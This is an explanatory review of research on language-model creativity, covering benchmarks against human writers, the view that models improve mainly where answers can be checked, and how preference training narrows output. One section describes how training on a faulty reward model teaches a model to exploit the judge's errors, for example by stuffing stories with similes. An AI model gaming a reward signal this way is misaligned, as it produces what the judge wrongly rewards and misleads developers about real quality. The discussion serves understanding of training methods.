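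GPT-5's texts were more effective than the students' on all four topics. Its lead was 0.84 standard deviations in fiction and up to 1.18 in the essays, so its average text was more effective than roughly 80% of the students' stories and up to 88% of their essays. But its essays were only as original as the eighth-graders', and its fiction was less original than the university students'.

The students' lead in originality is less secure than GPT-5's lead in effectiveness. It is based on only 25 human stories, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers ran a test that included a third group, 25 students who had written with help from GPT-2, a very old and weak model. The essay writers were schoolchildren and the fiction writers were university students, so the human advantage in fiction may come from the writers' age as much as from the kind of task.

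The researchers also sorted all the texts into four groups by their scores for originality and effectiveness. GPT-5 wrote about 73% of the "safe" group, which had high effectiveness and low originality, and its typical fault was to be polished but predictable. People wrote about 85% of the "plain" group, which had the lowest originality and middling effectiveness. People and GPT-5 contributed about equally to the group that scored high on both. An ordinary student's text was therefore more likely to be plain than to belong to that group.

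### Stories against professional writers

Models did much worse against professional authors. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) adapted a well-known psychological creativity test into a set of tests for short fiction, with help from creative writing experts. Experts then applied these tests to stories by seasoned writers and by models. According to Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, the models' stories passed three to ten times less often.

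The gap for short stories is far larger than for satirical headlines and roast jokes, perhaps because a short story has to hold a reader's interest for pages. But the short story result is from 2023, so it can't show how far GPT-5 or its successors are from a good professional writer.

### Newer and larger models

AI companies often present a new model as more creative than the last. Jay Olson, who co-wrote the Montréal study, notes in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Is that AI platform more creative than you?* that no robust measure exists for checking such claims.

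Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, tested 14 models in February and March 2025, compared the results with older ones, and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. On the word test, the models averaged the 60th percentile. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and an early version of Grok beat about 80% of people, but a small DeepSeek model beat only 23%. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 points, lower than the 84.6 that GPT-4 averaged in a 2023 experiment.

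The drop in scores from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is weak evidence about models in general. GPT-4o was trained separately, and the Montréal team had already found that GPT-4-turbo did worse on the word test than GPT-4. One company's changes to its models may have lowered their scores while other companies' models improved.

Haase and colleagues also asked models for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the results suggest that models may have improved. The average originality score for five objects was 3.67, compared with 3.22 for GPT-4 in March 2023. They treat this as no change because it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). But the increase was large, at 1.41 times the typical spread of the scores. With so few objects, only a very large increase would have been significant, so the data can't show whether the models had improved.

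All 14 models in the study were better than the average person at finding uses for objects, but only 3 of their 1,061 responses reached the top tenth of human responses. The same number of human responses would have included about 106 that good.

Zhuo and colleagues compared models by size instead of age. They gave the word test 700 times to each of 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. On average, a model ten times larger scored about 1.5 points higher, which is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of people's scores. The gain shrank as models got larger. The pattern held when they left out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not usually disclose model sizes.

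The same diminishing returns appeared when models wrote film plot summaries, but that experiment is weak evidence of how well models write fiction. The models received the titles and release years of 250 real films, so a model that knew a film could recall its plot. The score measured how much the words in each summary differed in meaning, and no reader judged the writing.

Some newer models do very well on the word test. GPT-5.4, released well after Haase and colleagues ran their experiments, scored highest of the 55 models tested in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). But a small change to the test can favour weaker models. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used a version in which the ten words must differ from one another but all relate to a given cue. Smaller model families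 often ranked as the most creative, while more advanced ones chose words that fitted the cue better but were less novel. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training cause this.

### Whether short tests predict good writing

A high score on the word test doesn't require imagination. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that chooses words by their distances in the embeddings, and it scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models. A model could also have memorised a list of distant words.

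Even for people, the link between the word test and creative work is weak. Researchers validated the word test against the task of finding uses for objects, and scores on the two correlated at 0.32 to 0.51. Scores on the uses task correlate at only about 0.2 with people's own reports of their creative achievements.

To check the word test on models, Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on it with their scores on three public leaderboards for creative writing. They also compared the leaderboard scores with scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning and has an answer key. The table gives the correlations, and its last column shows how well the word test predicts the part of a leaderboard score that MMLU-Pro doesn't predict.

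| Leaderboard | What models write | Who judges | Word test | MMLU-Pro | Word test, allowing for MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | Answers to users' own requests | Users, who pick the better of two | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing | Answers to 32 set prompts | Claude Sonnet, comparing pairs on nine criteria | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Mazur creative writing | Short stories with required elements | Several AI judges, answering about 18 questions | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

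The word test partly predicts all three, and it was the only short test to do so better than general ability alone would explain. The connecting-word task that Zhang and colleagues used also correlated with the leaderboards, but almost entirely because more capable models do better at both.

The word test did worst on Arena, the only one of the three with human judges. AI judges may favour the unusual vocabulary that earns points on the word test, much as the AI judges in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study rewarded complex language. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares automatic scores of finished stories with human judgements of 200 stories, half by people and half by five recent models, and reports that automatic scores also have clear limits as measures of creativity.

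No short test predicted how varied a model's answers would be when it received the same request repeatedly. GPT-5.4 put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 word lists. The short tests also did not clearly predict the quality of scientific ideas once Schapiro and colleagues accounted for general ability, though they compared only 20 to 22 models and could have missed a small effect. On LiveIdeaBench, where AI judges mark research ideas that models develop from a single keyword, scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on originality.

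### What story leaderboards measure

Arena's creative writing ratings have a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro scores, so differences in general ability could account for about three quarters of the variation in the ratings (0.87² ≈ 0.76). More capable models may write better. They may also win votes by following more carefully the instructions about length, form or content that users often include, regardless of the quality of their prose.

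Arena and EQ-Bench both produce Elo ratings, so neither shows how the top model compares with a good human writer. Mazur's leaderboard instead gives each story a mark, so a model can come close to the maximum. Every story must include required elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a central concept. AI judges check whether each element plays an adequate part and mark the overall quality of the narrative. A near-perfect mark therefore means that the story used the required elements and that the AI judges rated the narrative highly. A story could use a lighthouse keeper, a broken compass and a wish for revenge as required and still not be good enough for a magazine to publish.

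## The view that models improve mainly where answers can be checked

A model can practise a maths problem thousands of times without supervision because a program can compare every attempt with the stored answer, but no program can check a short story this way. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, a summary of her essay for *The Atlantic*, Jasmine Sun (2026) reports that this difference is the reason people most often give for models' weak writing. She talked to researchers, engineers, authors and people who label data for AI companies.

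Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that the best guide to whether AI will take over a job is whether a program can check the result. In the 1980s, he says, the best guide to whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down exact rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. Automatic checking matters now because it lets a model "practice", provided the model can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expects models to improve quickly at such tasks, "including possibly beyond the ability of top experts", and to lag in creative and strategic work. Without an automatic check, he argues, progress depends on imitation or on skills happening to carry over from other tasks.

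### How practice with a checker works

In training on checkable answers, a program marks a model's attempts, and the model shifts towards the kind of working that led to the successes. The program doesn't need to identify which step made the difference. Suppose the model sometimes tests its formula on a small number before relying on it, and attempts that include this check succeed more often. Over thousands of problems, the habit appears more often in successes than in failures, so it becomes more probable. A useless habit, such as restating the question, appears about equally in both and gains nothing. Karpathy, in a passage from his review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, says that models in this kind of training "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He describes this kind of training as the major new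 stage that year.

A model that learns only by copying worked solutions is limited by their quality. Practising against a checker removes this limit, because the checker can recognise a right answer without having to produce one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, points out that a task can be easier to check than to solve, about as hard, or harder. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

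Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He gives five conditions that make a task easy to train on. He doesn't apply them to comedy, but it is easy to do so.

| Wei's condition | Maths problem with a stored answer | Joke rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Often not |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Yes for one joke, but not for a story |
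| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Only with many raters |
| The result closely follows true quality | Almost always | Depends on the raters and their tastes |
| Solutions to one problem are easy to rank | No, they are right or wrong | Partly, since ratings come in degrees |

The joke meets the last condition better than the maths problem does. Wei notes that most benchmarks don't meet it, but that averaging right-or-wrong marks over many examples makes up for this.

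Developers can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. For a coding problem, once somebody has written the tests, a program can run them on any number of solutions. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players would settle many answers but somebody would still have to look up the obscure ones. A detailed marking scheme for short stories would probably help only partly too.

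### When a learned judge replaces the test

Very large numbers of people have rated *New Yorker* captions, and Arena collects votes on models' answers to creative requests, but those votes apply only to texts that already exist. Developers can check any new attempt at a maths problem against an answer key, whereas a new caption has no votes. They can use old votes to reward a model for choosing between captions, as Vural and colleagues did. To reward it for writing new ones, they need a reward model or an AI judge to predict how people would vote.

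Such a predictor can have consistent faults, and training will teach the model to exploit them. Suppose the better stories in a set of ratings also happened to contain more similes, and the reward model learned to raise the score slightly for each one. Training would then make similes more probable, in the same way that it made checking a formula more probable. After enough rounds, the stories would be full of similes and score very well, but readers would like them no better than before, and further training would make the problem worse.

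Much of an apparent improvement may be false when the judge makes errors. Suppose a model writes 16 jokes and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the joke's true quality plus an error, and quality and error vary independently, on bell curves of equal width. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Adding the error makes the scores √2 times as spread out as true quality, so the winning joke appears to be 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5 units better than average, where a unit is one standard deviation of true quality. Half of that lead is error, so the true gain is 1.25 units, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge.

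The faulty judge is well worth using for a single round of selection, since it gives about 70% of the possible improvement. Training repeatedly on its scores is riskier because the model can learn to produce what the judge wrongly rewards. The model will tend to add similes whenever that is easier than being funnier.

Tests for programs have loopholes as well. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) describes a fault in an app that AI agents helped him build. Their code matched payments to accounts by email address, although a customer may pay with one address and log in with another. The code looked plausible, and a test would have missed the fault unless someone had thought of that case. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, checking might be harder than training the models. But once a programmer notices the fault, a new test can rule it out for good.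 Nobody can write an equivalent test for similes without deciding how many are too many, and the answer differs from story to story.

### How many unreliable comparisons replace a reliable one

A judge's random errors do less lasting harm than consistent ones because they tend to cancel out, but cancelling them takes a lot of data. Suppose a judge compares two answers and picks the better one with probability $p$. Count each correct choice as a push of +1 in the right direction and each wrong choice as −1. The average push from one comparison is then

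$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

With $p = 0.99$ the average push is 0.98, and with $p = 0.6$ it is 0.2, which is 4.9 times weaker. The random scatter in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so making up for a push 4.9 times weaker takes 4.9² ≈ 24 times as many. In general, the number needed grows as

$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2p - 1)^2}$$

| Chance that a comparison is right | Average push | Comparisons needed, relative to 99% |
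|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 24 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 96 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,400 |

As judges become less accurate, the number of choices a developer needs from them rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Judges who are right three times out of four increase it only modestly. But when Vural and colleagues asked non-experts to tell a top-ten caption from one ranked about 1000th, the non-experts were right 54.7% of the time. If the crowd's ranking counts as the truth, a developer would need roughly a hundred times as many choices from them as from a nearly perfect judge.

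These figures assume that one of the two answers really is better, that every comparison has the same chance of being right, and that judges make mistakes independently. If all the raters have the same weakness for puns, hiring more of them won't cancel it out. The calculation also assumes that the scatter between comparisons is about the same however accurate the judge is. This is reasonable when the comparisons involve many different jokes, because most of the scatter then comes from differences between the jokes. If judges vote repeatedly on the same two jokes, the penalty for inaccuracy is larger. A majority vote of 60% judges then needs about 130 choices to match the 99% confidence of a single choice by the 99% judge.

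The chance of being right also depends on which jokes are compared. Most people can tell a very good joke from a dud, but their choice between two good jokes is close to random. As a model gets funnier, more of its attempts are about equally good, so each comparison provides less information. By contrast, a program that marks final answers in mathematics is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones.

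Human judgement is slow, too. A million comparisons at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and a 24-fold penalty would raise that to two hundred. AI judges are much faster, but their errors are more likely to be consistent. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can also collect votes very cheaply. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect slower progress in comedy than in mathematics, but it doesn't show that progress will stop.

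### Whether companies neglected writing

Models have been bad at some tasks that are easy to check. For example, they miscounted the letters in "strawberry", which any program can count. Karpathy mentions this in his 2026 talk and adds a second factor to his account, which is that companies choose which tasks to build training exercises for, and they build more where there is money to be made, as in programming. Companies have since fixed the strawberry problem, but Karpathy gives another example. If someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, some leading models may advise walking there.

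Chess shows the same influence. Karpathy suggests that GPT-4 may have played better than its predecessor partly because OpenAI put much more chess into its training data. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that people are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". The AI-written summary of the talk, which Karpathy read and published, gives a rough formula in which how far a skill stands out depends on verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula can't make exact predictions. But because it multiplies them, a high value for one can't make up for a value near zero in another. Fiction has excellent data coverage from centuries of novels, but by this formula models would still do poorly at it if companies gave it no attention in training.

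Sun also blames commercial neglect for models' poor writing, and thinks that the difficulty of checking writing may be the easiest problem to overcome. A "Writing Evaluator" employed by Scale AI told her that the job involved counting exclamation marks to assess tone and grading fan fiction for "factuality". Those instructions would produce bad training data however carefully people followed them. Sun sees the exclamation-mark counting as evidence that companies have made little effort, and argues that they could hire better judges. She points to the creative writing experts who drew up 14 criteria for short stories in *Art or Artifice?*. The criteria include whether the fictional world is believable to the senses and whether the plot turns are both surprising and appropriate.

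OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has more or less admitted this about one model. Users complained that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he replied, at a meeting with developers, "I think we just screwed that up." He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and had "limited bandwidth". OpenAI's announcements fit this explanation. It promoted GPT-4.5 in February 2025 partly as a help with writing, whereas its announcement of GPT-5.2 featured spreadsheets, presentations and code.

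This is good evidence that a company's priorities affect how its models write. If progress had only been slow, GPT-5.2's writing would have been no worse than GPT-4.5's, but users thought it was worse. However, they complained about readability, and a model could write clear English and still tell dull stories. GPT-5.2 is also only one model, and Altman promised that later ones would write better than GPT-4.5.

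Altman's reply leaves open whether OpenAI spent too little time on writing or whether training for other purposes damaged it. Sun suspects the latter, writing that other training goals "get in the way". If writing was only neglected, a company could improve it with more effort, without making the model worse at other tasks. If the goals conflict, improving a model's writing might make it worse at programming. Altman seems to expect no lasting conflict, because he said that even models built mainly for coding should write well.

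It is also hard to tell whether models improve slowly at a task because it is difficult or because companies neglect it, since companies are more likely to neglect tasks on which progress is expensive. If improving a model's jokes takes 24 times as many judgements as improving its algebra, a sensible company will spend its money on algebra unless people will pay a great deal for jokes. Programming is both easy to check and very profitable, so its rapid progress fits both explanations equally well.

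### The starting level and the speed of improvement

The lack of checkable answers in comedy explains how fast models improve at it better than it explains how good they were to begin with. Early results from BIG-Bench Extra Hard fit this, since reasoning models gained most on the kinds of task that developers can easily turn into training exercises with checkable answers. A model's starting level in comedy depends more on the jokes in its training text and on preference training, and that level was sometimes high. Before training on checkable answers had become a major stage, people rated ChatGPT 3.5's satirical headlines about as funny as *The Onion*'s.

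Models may have been improving faster on checkable tasks even before training on automatically marked answers became common, which Karpathy dates to 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, from 2024, was already much better than GPT-3.5 at character puzzles but not clearly better at stories. Developers may have used some automatic marking before 2025, but something else was probably helping models more with puzzles than with stories.

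Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved them. But he also observes that hard-to-check benchmarks struggle to become popular, so there are too few well-known ones to show how much slower progress has been on hard-to-check tasks. The law is also difficult to refute. Leading models failed most of the picture puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*, even though the puzzles have exact answers, but a defender of the law can reply that developers will get to them eventually. Wei did set a rough deadline, predicting that within "the next few years" AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

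In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend the argument from jokes and stories to scientific work. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test, AI agents did their own research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. This is relevant to fiction because a good research paper, like a good story, needs someone to judge what is worth doing. But research is also long and messy, and agents may fail because small mistakes add up, whether or not anyone can check the result. One round of rejected papers also can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

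Google's AlphaEvolve is a strong counterexample to another possible explanation, that models are good at following procedures and bad at inventing things, and that checking has little to do with it. Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a very clever form of guess-and-check, in which a system proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. No textbook procedure gives the answer, so someone has to invent a new arrangement. AlphaEvolve could generate any number of bad arrangements because a program could easily measure and discard them. Comedy writers also discard most of their ideas, but a person has to read a model's bad jokes to discard them.

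Models may also improve at writing without a checker for it, if some skills carry over from other tasks. The close link between Arena's creative writing ratings and general ability is consistent with this, although the link may not be due entirely to better prose.

Altman and the economist Tyler Cowen disagree about how far better judges could take a model. Sun writes that Altman guessed even GPT-7 might manage only the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem". Altman is more optimistic in the full conversation, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He declined to say which version would reach that level, and predicted that AI would one day write a 10-out-of-10 poem. He added that readers wouldn't care, because they want a person to have written it. Cowen expected models to reach 8.8 within a few years but perhaps never 10.

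Cowen thinks a good enough marking scheme might train a model to write very good poems, but he worries that whatever makes a poem great may lie outside any scheme. If so, more training on schemes could even be counterproductive. Altman answered that people who can't write a 10 may still recognise one, and "That might be all that we need." His answer applies Wei's point about sudoku to poetry, and it is plausible, since many good critics are not good poets.

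Cowen replied that perhaps only humanity as a whole decides which poems are great, in a process that depends on history. Altman thought that even this process could give a model some sort of signal, although he granted that a later generation may reject what an earlier one admired. If Cowen is right, poetry is more like the bison and broccoli diet than the sudoku. People may eventually agree on which poems are great, but a training procedure needs thousands of verdicts a day and cannot use ones that take a generation to reach.

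## The view that preference training makes outputs alike

One view is that preference training has made models' writing duller. A base model continues text in any of the ways people write, so its jokes and poems vary widely, and many are bad. Preference training then rewards the answers that most raters like. This removes much of the bad work but, on this view, also removes the unusual answers that good jokes and stories depend on.

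Narrowing of output, also called mode collapse, is a loss of variety in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. This does no harm on an objective question, since everyone who asks for the square root of 144 should get 12. But a joke loses most of its effect the second time, so a model that keeps repeating the same 25 jokes, as ChatGPT did in 2023, soon stops being funny to people who use it often.

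### How a slight taste for the familiar narrows output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who compared GPT-4o with Chinese volunteers) trace the problem to the raters in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters have even a slight preference for such text, a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will reproduce that preference, so a more accurate reward model would not help.

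A base model provides a rough measure of how familiar a text is, because it has learned from an enormous amount of writing and gives higher probabilities to more typical text. The score that an answer earns can then be split into parts:

$$s = q + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}} + \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is the score, $q$ is the answer's true quality, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the base model would give this answer to the request. The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly raters prefer familiar text, and is zero if they have no such preference. The term $\epsilon$ is noise that affects every answer to the same request equally.

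In preference training, developers look for the probabilities $p$ that give the highest average score, less a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}[s] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model would learn to give only the top-scoring answer. With it, the best solution is to multiply each base probability by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the first formula takes the place of $s$, the noise cancels out and the taste for familiar text becomes a power of the base probability:

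$$p_{\text{trained}} \propto (p_{\text{base}})^{\gamma} \, e^{q/\beta}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$, and the symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling". If raters prefer familiar text even slightly, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones.

Suppose a base model has three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the exponent $\gamma$ is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by that total gives the trained model's probabilities, about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Two people who ask for a joke will get the same one 38% of the time from the base model and 64% of the time from the trained model. Training changed only how often each joke appears, because the raters' taste decided between jokes of equal quality.

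A rare joke can still become as likely as a familiar one if it is better, but the third joke's lead in true quality over the first must be three times as large with an exponent of 3 as with an exponent of 1. On a maths problem, the quality term dominates because a wrong answer scores far below a right one. Familiarity then mostly affects how the model words its solution, which hardly matters.

### Whether raters have this taste

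To measure the raters' taste, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

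In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more familiar one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of the datasets had no separate ratings for correctness, and in one of them GPT-4 made the choices instead of people. Even in HelpSteer, raters may have been rewarding clarity, which is part of true quality, because two equally correct answers may differ in clarity and clear writing is often easy to predict. The raters were also judging helpfulness, and people may want more surprise from a joke than from advice about a tax form.

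The raters' measured taste for familiar text is also much weaker than in the example. The estimates of $\alpha$ apply to an answer's average familiarity per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, 0.57 must therefore be divided by 20, which gives about 0.03. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is about 1.3, and the three jokes have probabilities of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. An exponent of 3 would require a much smaller penalty, with $\beta$ at about 0.014. The raters' taste probably pushes models towards sameness, but it may not be strong enough to explain most of the narrowing.

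### Which stage of training loses the variety

Between next-word training and preference training, developers usually add a stage called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Tulu 3 is a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage, so researchers can see at which stage the outputs lose variety.

Zhang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter versions the first lines of poems, had them write each poem many times, and measured how much the results differed in meaning. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the same versions on games in which predictable players do badly. The opponent was a program with access to the probability of each of the model's moves. In rock paper scissors, it played the best reply to the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched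 the model's most likely hiding place. The game scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71 in hide and seek.

| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems (%) | 45.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Rock paper scissors | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 |
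| Hide and seek | +51.0 | +6.2 | −30.2 |

Preference training made the model more predictable on all three measures, but so did supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 25 of the 35 points lost in the poems, more than half of the loss in hide and seek, and a third of the loss in rock paper scissors.

Other studies also find effects at both stages. According to the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, preference training left models with less varied ideas than either base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two training processes and found that a model's own writing habits appear during supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training then strengthens some and weakens others.

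*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can leave its output either less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the examples. The layout of a chat may also reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the fixed markers separating a user's message from the model's reply make stories more alike.

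Some of the variety that preference training removes is not worth keeping. When asked for a poem, a base model may drift into an advertisement or a list of other poems. Its answers then differ greatly in meaning and score well for variety. A model that always writes a poem will score lower, but few users would object.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Allen School, 2026). The researchers collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. They report detailed results for 25 models. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average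 similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

Some answers matched word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

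Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means less than it seems to. Jiang and colleagues compared it only with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, and they describe that comparison as just a reference for the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

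Readers don't always agree with the similarity scores either. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' data. The program's scores correlated at only 0.42 with the ratings of similarity in meaning. The program scored one pair 0.85, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

The river metaphor is harder to dismiss. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The figure was 90.2% in answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so it favours the theory more than most of the others would. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online survey to find out, but left out the results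 because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do compare models with people, but only on short tests. They gave 22 models and 102 people the word test, a test of finding uses for everyday objects, and a third test in which each word must follow from the one before. These tests have a fixed format, so shared phrasing habits could not make the models look more alike than they were. For the main comparison, they used only one model from each of seven families, because models from the same company may resemble one another.

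Taken one at a time, the models' answers were as original as people's or more so, but they were much more like one another than people's answers were. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for product ideas. The right prompt made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different models still clustered around digital technology.

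A person who judges one answer may therefore be right to find it creative, even though a teacher who reads thirty finds the same idea repeated. All the models in Wenger and Kenett's study are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Qiu and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. Answers from the same model became more alike on most of the measures that changed, but the differences between models mostly grew.

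The formula for preference training can produce this pattern. Suppose two models start with the same probabilities for the three coffee jokes. With an exponent of 3, the chance that both give the same joke rises from 38% to 64%. If the second model instead starts with the probabilities reversed, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, each model still repeats itself more after training, but the chance that they agree falls from 29% to 11%. Preference training can make different models converge only if they already lean towards the same answers.

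Shared training text is a likely reason why different companies' base models would give similar outputs. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how models make legal judgements, points out that many leading models probably learn from overlapping collections of web pages. If most metaphors about time in those pages involve rivers, every company's base model will favour rivers even before raters judge its outputs. West and Potts found a clear example in a simpler task, asking Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The finished version answered 7 most of the time. The base model's answers were far closer to random, but 7 was already the most common, as it often is with people. The later training had strengthened a bias that the model had learned from text.

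Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause. They mention overlapping data and preference training, and the possibility that some models learned from text written by other models.

### Originality and pleasantness

The claim about preference training depends partly on what raters like, which West and Potts tested with poems. They had the base model of Llama 3.1 and two fully trained versions write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each subject, people compared random pairs from a pool of five poems per version. In separate sets of comparisons, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant, or which they preferred.

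The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one. Its coffee poem starts with adenosine and ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while one of the trained versions calls coffee "a soothing friend". Raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). A developer who rewards what such raters prefer will therefore get pleasant poems, but not necessarily original ones.

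However, the raters did not want to read most of what the base model wrote. Its poems had the lowest typical rank for preference, at 10.5 out of 15, although one won a contest outright. This supports the view that base models produce varied and uneven work, and it is also a good reason for preference training. The study was small, with only 60 poems, and four wins out of four could partly be luck. A contest also rewards a model for its single best poem, which favours models whose work varies a lot in quality.

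The conditional word test, which Nakajima and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures a similar trade-off without raters. They added a cue to the ordinary word test because ten nouns chosen at random from a dictionary had scored at least as high on it as every model family they tried. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash produced words such as "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation". Novelty is the average distance between the words, as before. Appropriateness is their average closeness to the cue, and a model's novelty counted only if its words were more appropriate than random ones.

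Every model passed that check over 539 cues, so the smaller models' higher novelty did not come from answers unrelated to the cue. Eleven people also took the test, and the smaller models' novelty was closer to theirs than the advanced models' was. The advanced models' answers stayed closer to the cue than people's usually did.

The theory predicts this pattern if advanced models have had more preference training, but the pattern doesn't show that preference training caused it, because advanced models are also larger and have had other kinds of training. Sticking closely to a cue is also not always a fault, since someone who wants names for a seafood restaurant would probably prefer ten that suggest fish.

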